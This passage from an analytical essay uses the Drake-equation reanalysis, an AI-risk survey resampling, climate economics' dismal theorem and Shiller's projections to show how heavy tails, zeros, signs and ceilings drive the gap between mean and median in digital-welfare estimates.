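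With these medians, a draw at the new centre has a total of 46 trillion. Its density under the original distribution is 1/6,800 of its density under the new one, so its weighted value is 6.8 billion. A draw at the old centre has a total of 1 million and a weight of 6,800, which also gives 6.8 billion. Every draw gives exactly this value, so a single draw is enough to find the mean. Beh and colleagues call the corresponding distribution for estimating a probability "zero-variance".

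An analyst who could find the perfect shift would already know the mean, but an imperfect shift works nearly as well. If the new distribution centres the total 3 standard deviations above the original median instead of the perfect 4.2, about 320 draws give a standard error of 10% of the mean.

Beh and colleagues show that if the new distribution used in importance sampling gives a rare event much less probability than the original does, plain simulation converges at some sample sizes where importance sampling does not. They also suggest that when both methods converge, plain simulation may converge faster, even when importance sampling uses the distribution that is optimal in their setting. The case for importance sampling is therefore strongest when the important draws are too rare for plain simulation to reach. Discarding or capping the largest draws would also steady the average, but it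 would change the distribution whose mean the analyst is estimating.

A plot can show what the mean depends on, whichever method produces it. The horizontal axis runs through the percentiles of the total, and the curve gives the share of the mean that comes from totals below each percentile. Economists use the same plot, the Lorenz curve, for the distribution of income. They often summarise it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person has nearly all of it. The formula in Romeo and colleagues gives a coefficient of 0.68 for a lognormal with a width of 2, 0.95 for a width of 4 and 0.997 for a width of 6. In the worked example, totals below the 99th percentile contribute only 3% of the mean, and totals below the 99.99th contribute 32%. A funder who sees this plot beside the figure of 6.8 billion can ask the analyst what the number of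 instances and their welfare would have to be in the top 1% of cases, and whether those values could occur together.

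## The Drake equation reanalysis and how far it carries over

The Milky Way has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life arising around each one should have produced many civilisations, yet astronomers have found no trace of any. Analysts usually make the numerical case for this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, by multiplying one best guess for each factor of the Drake equation. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox disappears if they replace these guesses with probability distributions. The resulting model has a mean far above its median, as digital welfare estimates do, but its long tail runs in the opposite direction.

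### A toy model with nine factors

Sandberg and colleagues begin with an invented example in which nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. An analyst who uses the midpoint of every range, 0.1, gets a chance of one in a billion per star. With that estimate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have an expected 100 stars with intelligent life, and the chance of having none would be 3.7 × 10^−44, so an empty galaxy would be very puzzling.

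When they drew the nine factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The expected number of stars with intelligent life is still 100, because the factors are independent and their means are unchanged. But the median is only about 9, and about 82% of draws fall below the mean. Each factor is 0.2 times a random number between 0 and 1, so the total is 51,200 times the product of nine such numbers. That product has a mean of 1/512, which gives 100, and a median of about 1/5,800, which gives 9.

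The two answers differ because the calculations average at different stages. If the expected number of civilisations is N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^(−N). The correct calculation computes e^(−N) for each possible N, then averages the results. The point-estimate calculation averages N first, getting 100, then computes e^(−100). Only low values of N make e^(−N) appreciable, so the correct answer depends on how probable those values are. If the crowded galaxies in the simulation had a hundred times as many civilisations, the mean would be much higher, but an empty galaxy would be almost as likely as before.

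Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog review of the paper, illustrates the same point with a single factor, a coin toss. If God creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average is 5 billion. Finding none is not a paradox, because it only means that the coin landed tails. The review concludes that "the mean is meaningless" for that question.

### Two estimates for the real equation

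Forgan (2008), in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, had already criticised the Drake equation for relying on averages, and simulated the galaxy star by star. His simulations mainly describe variation in the world, such as differences in the masses and ages of stars. He kept many of the biological parameters the same in every hypothesis he tested, assuming that Earth's biosphere is typical. Sandberg and colleagues instead modelled their uncertainty about how hard it is for life to begin, which nobody knows even for an average planet.

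Published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them exceed 100. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" built one distribution for this number by repeatedly picking a published guess for each factor at random and multiplying them together. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100. There was a 30% chance of fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy, and a 10% chance of a figure below 10^−10, which would make humanity alone in the observable universe. When the analysis was repeated on random resamples of the literature, the first probability ranged from 27% to 52% and the second from 0.2% to 20%.

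Randomly combining values from different authors may count one obstacle to life twice or miss it altogether, because authors disagree about which requirements for life belong under "habitable planets" and which belong under "planets with life". It also treats an author's optimism about one factor as unrelated to their optimism about the others.

The second distribution uses the team's own judgement. For six of the seven factors, they chose a log-uniform distribution, which makes every order of magnitude within a range equally likely. Its median is the midpoint on the log scale, and its mean is (b − a) / ln(b/a) for a range from a to b. The table gives their ranges, with medians and means calculated from those formulas.

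| Factor | Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | 10 | 21.5 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Fraction of habitable planets with life | separate model | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Fraction of those with intelligent life | 0.001 to 1 | 0.032 | 0.14 |
| Fraction of those with a detectable civilisation | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
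| Years a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion | 1 million | 543 million |
| Product of the column | | about 2,000 | about 28 million |

The product of the means is close to the 27 million civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues report from their simulation, but the product of the medians doesn't match their median of 0.32. They find a 52% chance of fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy and a 38% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. The low median and the high chance that humanity is alone both come mainly from the fraction of habitable planets with life.

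### The life-formation factor

Sandberg and colleagues treat the origin of life as a random event. If a planet would have r such events on average during the time available, the chance of at least one is

**fraction of habitable planets with life = 1 − e^(−r)**

The rate r is the product of the time available, the volume of suitable chemical mixture and the rate of events per unit of volume and time. The reanalysis allows three orders of magnitude of uncertainty for the time and at least 20 for the volume. The rate per unit of volume and time is far more uncertain because random assembly slows down exponentially as the required molecule gets larger. A protein of moderate size would take more than 10^200 times the present age of the universe to fold by random search. Evolution has produced proteins that fold much faster, but a comparable shortcut before life began is speculative. The size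 and complexity of the first step therefore affect the exponent, so uncertainty about them can change the estimated rate by many orders of magnitude.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives r, the expected number of times life begins on a habitable planet, a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. In about half of the distribution, r is far above 1 and nearly every habitable planet has life. In the other half, r is far below 1 and the fraction of habitable planets with life is almost equal to r, which might be 10^−20 or 10^−60. The mean fraction is therefore about 0.5, and the median is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63.

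Because the fraction cannot exceed 1, the enormous values in the upper half of r hardly affect the mean. If the Drake equation used r itself, the lognormal formula would put the mean of this one factor at about 10^2,878. The fraction has no such limit at the low end, so it can be a hundred orders of magnitude below its median, but it cannot reach twice its median. The other six factors are symmetric on the log scale, and this one's asymmetry also explains why the medians in the table do not multiply to 0.32.

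Uncertainty about this factor alone is almost enough to produce the result. When Sandberg and colleagues set the other six factors to the most optimistic values in the literature and left only this one uncertain, they found a 41% chance of fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy. They report that raising the median of r by ten orders of magnitude, to about one event per planet per year, has only a minor effect.

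### How the lack of evidence changes the estimate

All of these figures describe what someone might believe before considering what astronomers have observed. Sandberg and colleagues then apply Bayes' rule, which lowers the probability of each value of N according to how poorly it fits those observations. They use four versions of the observation because it is unclear how strongly the failure to detect other civilizations should count as evidence.

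| Observation | Mean N | Median N | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 2.5 million | 0.19 | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs (59 light years) | 78,000 | 0.0048 | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of other galaxies | 19 million | 1.2 × 10^−15 | 66% | 54% |
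| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 0.072 | 8.1 × 10^−35 | 99.6% | 85% |

Silence from 1,000 stars lowers the mean by a factor of eleven but the median by a factor of less than two. In a galaxy of 300 billion stars, a sample that small is likely to contain a civilisation only if there are hundreds of millions of them. The observation therefore removes those very high values, which account for most of the mean, and barely changes the rest of the distribution.

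The survey of other galaxies does the reverse, lowering the mean by 30% and the median by more than 14 orders of magnitude. It was a search for civilisations that use most of the starlight in their galaxy, and the update uses only a 50% chance that such technology is possible. If it is impossible, the survey would find nothing however many civilisations there are. Finding none therefore at most halves the weight of crowded universes relative to empty ones, and the mean stays high. The median falls so far because the lower tail is spread so thinly, with less than 1% of the probability in each order of magnitude. Before the update, N had about a 35% chance of being below 10^−15, and a modest shift of weight towards empty universes raises that to 50%.

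Sandberg and colleagues also allow for the possibility that people would systematically fail to recognise aliens. Their settlement figures show how much this affects the mean number of civilisations. Silence is nearly certain if N is below 10^−10, and observing it raises the probability of such a low N from 38% to 85%, so the prior chance of silence in that model must have been about 45%. Suppose there is also a 10% prior chance of systematic failure, in which case silence is certain. By Bayes' rule, observing silence raises that chance to about 20%. The chance of fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy is still about 90%, but the mean is about 5 million instead of 0.072.

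The four observations mostly change the estimate of the factor that was most uncertain to begin with, as Sandberg and colleagues also stress in their popular summary. They lower the median fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but never lower the median lifetime of a civilisation by much more than half. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that life is probably rare because it seldom begins, so the lack of any sign of other civilisations is only very weak evidence that civilisations like ours are short-lived.

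### Criticisms of the Drake result

The University of Oxford listed the paper by Sandberg and colleagues as a working paper, not a journal article, in the UK's 2021 research assessment. Much of the criticism has appeared online. One critic checked six of the lowest published values for the origin of life and of intelligence against their sources and reported that four did not match. That weakens the paper's literature-based estimate, because the lower tail of that estimate depends on a few very low values.

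Critics have also objected that the standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude has no clear justification and largely determines the result. If the fraction of habitable planets with life is instead log-uniform between 0.01 and 1, and the other six factors stay the same, the chance of fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy falls from 52% to about 20%. The chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe falls from 38% to zero, because the lower bounds of the seven ranges now multiply to 10^−7, well above the 10^−10 needed for humanity to be alone. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy drops only from 28 million to 12 million.

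The claim about the observable universe depends entirely on how improbable the origin of life might be, while the claim about the Milky Way is more robust, because an outcome with a 20% chance is not surprising. The paper's defence of its wide distribution is that no one has shown how life begins. Setting a floor of 0.01 means claiming that life has some reasonably easy way to begin.

Another objection is that learning of a new way life might begin could widen the distribution and lower the estimated chance of life, because a fraction cannot exceed 1 and extra uncertainty can only stretch it downwards. That result would come from a mistake in setting up the model, since the rates of alternative routes should be added and only the probabilities of necessary steps multiplied. If a second independent route were as uncertain as the first, life would be rare only if both rates were tiny, and the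 mean fraction would rise from 0.5 to about 0.75. A second necessary step of the same kind would lower the mean to about 0.25. Sandberg and colleagues discuss alternative genetic systems, which might help or hinder the evolution of complex life, so an analyst has to decide case by case whether an uncertainty adds a route or a necessary step.

The deepest dispute is about what follows from our own existence. Life's early appearance on Earth might suggest that life starts easily, but Sandberg and colleagues accept that selection effects weaken this evidence, since observers can only find themselves on planets where life started. Some theories of these effects also give more weight to possibilities that contain more observers. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies this idea to the spread of life between stars. On this view, we are probably in a universe where life spreads this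 way, because such universes would contain perhaps a billion times more civilisations. This makes the Fermi paradox sharper.

This kind of weighting makes the mean relevant again. If an analyst weights every value of N by N in the model with a mean of 27 million, the chance that N is below 1 drops from 52% to less than one in 50 million, because those cases contribute almost nothing to the mean. That figure doesn't account for the lack of detected signals, which raises the chance that N is below 1. Whether an empty galaxy should surprise anyone therefore depends partly on an unsettled question in the philosophy of probability.

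### A transfer to the risk from AI

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applied the resampling method to the probability that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes a catastrophe. The essay uses a model by Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six steps, including people having strong incentives to build these systems and the systems scaling up to disempower humanity. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The average answers ranged from 57.0% to 97.2%, and their product was 18.7%. Respondents who gave one overall probability averaged 23.2%.

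Bates then randomly drew one respondent's answer for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and the essay gives 1.6% as its best estimate. Open Philanthropy awarded the essay a third prize of $25,000 in a contest for essays on AI risk, but noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

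The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, an analyst converts each simulated probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of simulations, and converts the result back to a probability. Some forecasters prefer this average when they combine the opinions of equally well-informed people. Readers of the essay objected that it is the wrong average for uncertainty about which world we live in. If a fair coin decides whether a risk is 1% or 49%, the catastrophe happens 25% of the time, but the geometric mean of odds is 9%. Anyone who used 9% as betting odds would lose money on average. Readers also checked the 1.6% against the simulation, which gave a 7.6% chance of a world with a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%.

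The ordinary mean of the simulated risks was 9.65%. The fall from 9.65% to 1.6% came from the choice of average, not from uncertainty about the six steps, because resampling independent factors leaves the product of their ordinary means unchanged. The original 18.7% was higher than both because the survey averages were also geometric means of odds, which give extra weight to answers close to 100%.

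The Drake result does not support the geometric mean either, because the chance of an empty galaxy is the ordinary mean of e^(−N) over all the draws. The point-estimate calculation fails because e^(−N) is a sharply curved function of N, so its average is very different from its value at the average N. This problem does not arise for the chance of a single catastrophe, which is the average of the simulated risks.

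Bates puts more weight on the shape of the distribution than on the headline figure and recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether the world is low-risk or high-risk. That advice holds despite the objection about averages, because a study that showed whether we live in a 1% world or a 49% world could change what a funder does, even though the overall probability beforehand is 25%.

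The model's structure is a remaining weakness. All six steps have to occur, so a respondent who gave 50% to each because anything else felt overconfident would imply a total risk of 1.6%. If the same person gave 50% to each of six independent routes to catastrophe, any one of which was enough, the implied risk would be 98%. Bates acknowledges that the results hold only under specific assumptions about structure and calls for further work on them.

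### Where the parallel with digital welfare breaks down

The Drake reanalysis estimates the probability that the galaxy is empty, which cannot be determined from the mean alone. A funder of work on digital minds more often wants to know how much welfare is at stake, and the median is not enough to work that out. The equivalent of an empty galaxy is also unlikely in the worked example from earlier sections. If the systems are sentient, the chance of a total below one human-equivalent year per calendar year is about one in 2,000.

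The long tails also extend in opposite directions. If Sandberg and colleagues had made the rate at which life forms ten times as uncertain on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 500 orders of magnitude, the mean number of civilisations would have stayed at about 28 million, but the median would have dropped from 0.32 to about 0.01, and an empty galaxy would have been more likely. In the worked example, widening the interval for welfare per subjective year raised the mean total without moving the median.

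A large mean-median ratio does not show which kind of tail an estimate has. The ratio is about 84 million in the Drake model and 6,800 in the worked example, yet the Drake mean is much easier to estimate by simulation. The Drake factors all have upper limits, so 10,000 draws give a standard error of about 26% of the mean, compared with 68 times the mean in the worked example. How much of this difference remains depends on whether the number of instances and the intensity of their welfare also have upper limits.

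The two estimates also differ in the evidence available. Astronomers can look for civilisations, and failing to find any is direct evidence about the total, so Bayes' rule passes most of the change on to the most uncertain factor. Nobody can observe the total welfare of digital minds. Companies can count the systems they run and log how long they run them, but these records give little evidence of whether the systems are sentient or how intense their experiences are, and there is no agreed test for either. In the worked example, even if an analyst knew the number of instances and their running time exactly, welfare per subjective year would still span four orders of magnitude, and the mean total would still be 50 times the median.

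## Zeros, signs, limits and the shape of the tail

In the worked example so far, the systems are sentient, only the size of their welfare matters, and the total stays lognormal however far out the tail goes. Relaxing these assumptions can change the mean enormously without changing the median, or the reverse.

### A spike at zero

The example's 10% chance of sentience leaves a 90% chance that the total is exactly zero. The full credence distribution therefore has a spike at zero. A lognormal cannot include that spike because zero has no logarithm, so the lognormal describes only the remaining 10%.

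| Total, in human-equivalent years | If the systems are sentient | With a 10% chance of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 million | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 220 million | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 1 billion | 1 million |
| 99th percentile | 17 billion | 220 million |
| Mean | 6.8 billion | 680 million |

If the systems have only a 10% chance of being sentient, and the total is zero when they are not, the mean falls tenfold, but the 95th percentile falls a thousandfold, to the old median of 1 million. The total exceeds 1 million only if the systems are sentient (a 10% chance) and the lognormal draw is above its median (a 50% chance), which gives a 5% chance overall.

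The median is zero until the probability of sentience passes 50%. It is about 170 human-equivalent years at 51% and about 17,000 at 60%. The mean, by contrast, rises in proportion to the probability.

Multiplying every simulated total by 0.1, the probability of sentience, gives the right mean but a median of 100,000, even though there is a 90% chance that the total is zero. Drawing a yes or no for sentience in each round gives the right percentiles, but about 90% of the draws are then zeros, which add no information about the tail. Simulating only the sentient case and adding the 90% probability of zero afterwards is more efficient.

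The 10% is itself a guess, but uncertainty about it doesn't change the mean as long as the average probability stays at 10%. Suppose the analyst gives equal credence to two theories of consciousness, one implying a 19% chance of sentience and the other a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, and the mean total is proportional to that average, so the mean is still 680 million.

Modelling the probability as a lognormal breaks this rule. With a median of 10% and a 90% interval from 1% to 100%, the average probability becomes 27%, which nearly triples the mean total. The mean total rises because the average probability is higher, not because the probability is uncertain. The lognormal also gives a 5% chance that the probability is above 100%.

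The rule also assumes that both theories give the same mean total if the systems are sentient. Suppose the 19% theory attributes sentience to simple systems with faint experiences, and so gives a mean of 1 billion, while the 1% theory gives 12.6 billion. The average of these is 6.8 billion, as before. But the overall mean is half of 19% of 1 billion plus half of 1% of 12.6 billion, or about 160 million instead of 680 million. It is lower because, if the systems are sentient, the theory with the smaller total is probably the right one.

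Uncertainty about the 10% chance of sentience can change the median if some systems may be sentient and others not. If there are ten kinds of system, each with 100,000 human-equivalent years at stake and an independent 10% chance of sentience, there is a 65% chance that at least one kind is sentient, and the median total is 100,000 years. If instead two theories are equally likely, and one gives each kind a 19% chance while the other gives each a 1% chance, there is a 51% chance that none is sentient, and the median is zero. The mean is 100,000 years in both cases.

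### Positive and negative welfare

A lognormal quantity is always positive, so it can describe how much welfare is at stake but not whether the lives go well or badly. The size may be enough for deciding how much research digital welfare deserves, but deciding whether to create more digital minds also requires knowing the sign.

Suppose that, if the systems are sentient, their lives have a 55% chance of being good overall and a 45% chance of being bad, and the size of the total follows the same lognormal distribution either way. The good outcomes add 0.55 × 6.8 billion, or 3.7 billion, human-equivalent years to the mean, and the bad outcomes subtract 3.0 billion. The net mean is about 680 million, or 68 million after multiplying by the 10% chance of sentience.

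Both numbers in that subtraction depend on the far tail, so a small change to either can reverse the result. So far, the 90% interval for welfare per subjective year has been 0.001 to 10. If the analyst widens it slightly for bad lives, to between 0.00088 and 11.3, the bad outcomes subtract a little more than 3.7 billion and the net mean falls just below zero. The median size of the total is still 1 million for both good and bad lives. Nobody can estimate the intensity of digital suffering precisely enough to tell those two intervals apart.

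Simulation makes this worse, because the sign of the mean in a run of 10,000 draws often depends on the signs of a few draws. About two in five such runs would give a negative mean even if the true mean were positive.

The percentiles are steadier but leave out most of what matters. With both the spike and the sign included, the total has a 4.5% chance of being negative, a 90% chance of being zero and a 5.5% chance of being positive. Its 90% interval therefore runs from zero to about 3,700 human-equivalent years and contains no negative values, even though a negative total is nearly as likely as a positive one.

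These figures treat welfare as having the same sign across the whole population. A real population could include both happy and suffering systems, and the total would then depend on their average welfare, which could be close to zero even if many individual lives were intensely good or bad. So an analyst who wants to know how much suffering there is has to estimate the good and bad lives separately.

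### The same percentiles, different means

Analysts often start from a median and a 90% interval, then choose a curve that fits them. That choice can matter more than the median and interval themselves. The table compares four curves for a quantity with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.001 to 1,000, which is as wide as the interval for the worked example's total.

| Curve | 75th percentile | Chance of exceeding 1 million | Chance of exceeding 1 billion | Mean |
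|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 46 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| Lognormal | 17 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 6,800 |
| Log-logistic | 13 | 1 in 362 | 1 in 6,860 | infinite |
| Log-t (3 degrees of freedom) | 9 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 340 | infinite |

The log-uniform distribution has no values above about 2,150. In the log-logistic, the chance of exceeding x is 1 / (1 + x^a), where a is 0.43 for this interval. The log-t replaces the lognormal's bell curve with a Student-t distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails, especially when it has few degrees of freedom.

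The log-logistic has an infinite mean because its upper tail shrinks too slowly. Far out in the tail, a value ten times as large is only 2.7 times less likely to be exceeded, so each order of magnitude adds nearly four times as much to the mean as the one before. The mean would be finite only if the 90% interval spanned less than about 2.6 orders of magnitude. The log-t's tail shrinks even more slowly, so its mean is infinite however narrow the interval is.

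Asking an expert more questions about the middle of the range can rule out particular curves. For example, an expert whose 75th percentile is 17 has a reason to reject the log-uniform in the table. But no amount of evidence about the middle can determine the mean. Suppose the analyst keeps the lognormal up to its 99th percentile, about 17,500, and changes only the top 1%. Moving that 1% down to 17,500 gives a mean of about 380, while replacing it with a tail like the log-logistic's gives an infinite mean. Any observation below 17,500 is equally probable under both versions, so even a million such observations could not distinguish them.

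Climate economists have the same problem with physical quantities. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. One has the thin tail of a normal distribution and the other has the heavy tail of a Pareto distribution, in which probabilities fall as a power of the temperature. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The probability of exceeding 6°C is three times as high under the Pareto as under the normal, and the probability of exceeding 10°C is 20,000 times as high.

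In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) makes a similar comparison for warming by the end of the century. The chance of exceeding 4.5°C is about 10% under both his exponential and Pareto curves, but the chance of exceeding 20°C is 0.0045% under the exponential and 1.7% under the Pareto. He knows of no data that could test which curve is right. Even less evidence is available for digital welfare, because the uncertainty is about a single unknown total and not a series of observed ones. An analyst can ask an expert for the 99.9th percentile, but the answer is useful only if the expert can tell a one-in-2,000 chance from a one-in-362 chance.

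### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The "dismal theorem" in climate economics is the best-known case of a mean that depends on an unobserved tail. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one more unit in the future. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less, so the answer depends heavily on the worst futures.

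The argument starts with the lognormal case. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set to 1. The value of an extra unit of future consumption is proportional to e^(−ηY), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation s, the average of e^(−ηY) is finite and contains the factor exp(η²s²/2), by the same formula that gives the mean of a lognormal.

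Nobody knows s. Weitzman supposes that researchers estimate it from a limited number of observations, using Bayes' rule and a prior that does not depend on the unit of measurement. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about s turns the bell curve into a Student-t. The probability of a very bad Y then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The average value of an extra unit is therefore infinite, however many observations researchers collect.

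The same mathematics applies when an analyst of digital welfare is unsure how wide to make a distribution. Suppose the total in the worked example is equally likely to have a width of 5 or 7 orders of magnitude, instead of 6. The median stays at 1 million and the 90% interval hardly changes, but the mean rises 12-fold, to 82 billion, because exp(sigma²/2) increases far more when the width goes from 6 to 7 than it decreases when the width goes from 6 to 5. If the width can vary without limit, as in the theorem, the total follows a log-t distribution, which has an infinite mean.

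Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, and his theorem avoids it by including a floor under consumption, derived from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. The answer is then finite, but it depends largely on the choice of floor and grows without limit as people value civilisation's survival more highly. Suppose η is 2 and society values its survival at 1,000 times its present consumption. The floor is then about 0.1% of present consumption, and people would give up 83% of what they have to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If they value survival at 100 times consumption, the floor is about 1% and they would give up 33%.

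For a fixed floor, the estimate approaches its true value as observations accumulate. But however many observations there are, a low enough floor can make the estimate arbitrarily large again. Weitzman attributes this to the fact that most observations fall in the middle of a distribution, so they provide little information about outcomes far outside experience.

He accepts that prior knowledge can solve the problem in some cases. Scientists know enough about asteroid orbits and past impacts to assign a low probability to a very large impact, which he estimates is about 10,000 times less likely over two centuries than a climate cataclysm. Digital welfare estimates lack this kind of prior knowledge, because nobody has recorded how intensely even one digital mind feels.

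### Replies to the theorem

Other economists replied that the dismal theorem depends on unusually strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that its conditions do not hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, distinguishes "weak tail dominance", where the tail matters but the answer settles down, from "strong tail dominance", where it never settles. Suppose engineers are deciding how far from a fault line to build, and they plan for earthquakes expected once a century, then for rarer and rarer ones. The safe distance eventually stops changing much under weak tail dominance, but under strong tail dominance, as in the dismal theorem, it keeps growing and there is no best answer.

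Strong dominance requires that the value of an extra unit of consumption grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that the probability of extreme losses fall slowly enough not to cancel that growth. Nordhaus finds the first condition implausible because it implies spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 10^−1,000,000.

To check the second, he measured falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail of these falls roughly follows a power law, with an exponent between 2.3 and 4.5 depending on the sample. In his simplified model, the average is infinite only if η is at least 1 plus the exponent. For an exponent of 3, that means an η of at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. But the lowest exponent requires an η of only about 3.3, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck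 gives for the economics literature. The data also cover only disasters that countries survived, so Weitzman's objection about extrapolating beyond experience applies to them.

Nordhaus also looked for a physical limit on climate sensitivity. In Antarctic ice cores, temperature and carbon dioxide rise together partly because warming releases more carbon dioxide. A simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide therefore overstates how much the gas warms the planet, so the result is an upper bound. He obtained about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide and suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C, which rules out strong dominance. The ice cores cover a limited range of concentrations, since carbon dioxide never exceeded 300 parts per million in their 800,000-year record but had passed 390 in the atmosphere by 2011. Weitzman had also argued that a limit on temperature would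 not be enough, because nobody knows how bad the highest temperatures would be.

Pindyck shows that if the value of an extra unit stops growing once warming reaches some ceiling, its average is finite even with a Pareto tail. The thin-tailed exponential can then give the higher figure, and with η at 2 it does so for any ceiling up to almost 10°C. Raising the ceiling affects the Pareto figure much more. That figure rises from about 13 times the value without warming when the ceiling is 10°C to about 28 times when it is 30°C, while the exponential figure never exceeds 13 times. He concludes that whether a tail is fat or thin does not settle the result by itself, because the result also depends on how harm grows with temperature.

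In a 2011 article, Weitzman describes the same dependence as a race between falling probabilities and rising damages. He criticises the standard damage function of the time, under which 10°C of warming reduces world output by only 19%. If that loss came after two centuries, it would equal lowering annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. He accepts that a fat-tailed temperature distribution has little practical effect without a much harsher damage function. The two sides disagree mainly about how extreme the outcomes could be and who should have to prove it.

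In another reply, Nordhaus points out that the theorem does not include policies, and that an infinite expected loss need not make the benefit of a policy infinite. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy. Likewise, the tail of a digital welfare estimate matters much less to a funder whose influence has a limit. Suppose a programme for digital minds can protect at most 1 million human-equivalent years a year. If the systems are sentient, the lognormal gives the programme a mean benefit of about 590,000 human-equivalent years a year. The log-logistic with the same median and interval gives about 600,000, even though its mean total is infinite.

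### Ceilings from computing power, energy and time

The true total cannot be infinite, because computers, electricity and time are limited. The worked example can account for this by reducing any total above a ceiling to that ceiling. The table shows how this affects the mean before the 10% chance of sentience is applied. The median is 1 million in every row.

| Ceiling, in human-equivalent years | Chance that the uncapped total is higher | Mean total |
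|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.4% | 290 million |
| 100 billion | 0.3% | 800 million |
| 1 trillion | 0.05% | 1.7 billion |
| 10 trillion | 0.006% | 3.0 billion |
| None | | 6.8 billion |

A ceiling of 100 billion affects only three draws in a thousand but lowers the mean by a factor of more than eight. Discarding those draws instead of reducing them to the ceiling would lower the mean further, to about 490 million. With the ceiling, 10,000 draws give a standard error of about 9% of the mean. That precision comes entirely from the ceiling, so it is not evidence that the ceiling is in the right place.

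The choice of ceiling also matters more when the tail is heavier. For a quantity with a median of 1 and the six-order interval used earlier, a ceiling of 100,000 gives a mean of 800 for the lognormal and about 1,300 for the log-logistic, so the choice of curve hardly matters. With a ceiling of 100 million, the mean is 4,500 for the lognormal and 68,000 for the log-logistic.

The median and the 90% interval don't change with the ceiling, so an analyst has to justify the ceiling with separate evidence. Computing power is the most promising source. Dividing Shiller's illustrative 2 × 10^25 operations a second for 2050 by Carlsmith's 10^15 for a human brain gives a limit of 20 billion subjective years per calendar year, even if the chips did nothing else. Capping the product of the number of instances and their subjective time at that limit lowers the mean total from 6.8 billion to 2.4 billion.

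Electricity supply sets a similar limit. If running one mind at human speed takes 100 watts, one terawatt supports 10 billion subjective years per year, and at 10 watts per mind, it supports 100 billion. Both limits depend on how efficiently a computer can produce experience, so they are themselves uncertain by orders of magnitude.

Time sets a firm limit only if welfare depends on objective duration. Capping subjective years per instance at 1 lowers the mean total only to 5.3 billion, because this factor was already the narrowest.

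None of these limits applies to welfare per subjective year, which has no agreed maximum. Capping this factor at 10, in addition to limiting computing power, lowers the mean total from 2.4 billion to about 540 million. A cap of 100 lowers it to 1.2 billion. There is no evidence like the ice cores to help the analyst choose between these caps, so this part of the mean depends on a judgement about how intense experience can be.

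The calculation should also include uncertainty about the ceiling. If the ceiling on the total is equally likely to be 10 billion or 1 trillion, the mean is the average of the two results in the table, about 1.0 billion, compared with 800 million for a fixed ceiling of 100 billion, the midpoint on the log scale. Even a small chance that there is no effective ceiling raises the mean a lot. Putting 10% probability on the uncapped lognormal and 90% on a ceiling of 100 billion gives a mean of 1.4 billion, nearly half of which comes from the uncapped case.

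## The gap between mean and median in published estimates

The worked example uses invented inputs, so its 6,800-fold gap between mean and median is only an illustration. The gaps in published estimates of digital minds are smaller, largely because the estimates cover only the number of systems, not how much each one's experience matters. In the most detailed of these estimates, a December 2025 report, Shiller projects the numbers of sixteen kinds of digital mind, from virtual friends to military drones, and adds them up.

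| Year | Median | Mean | Mean / median | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.82 million | 265 million | 55 | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 9.9 | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 9.3 | 43 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 9.2 | 63 billion |
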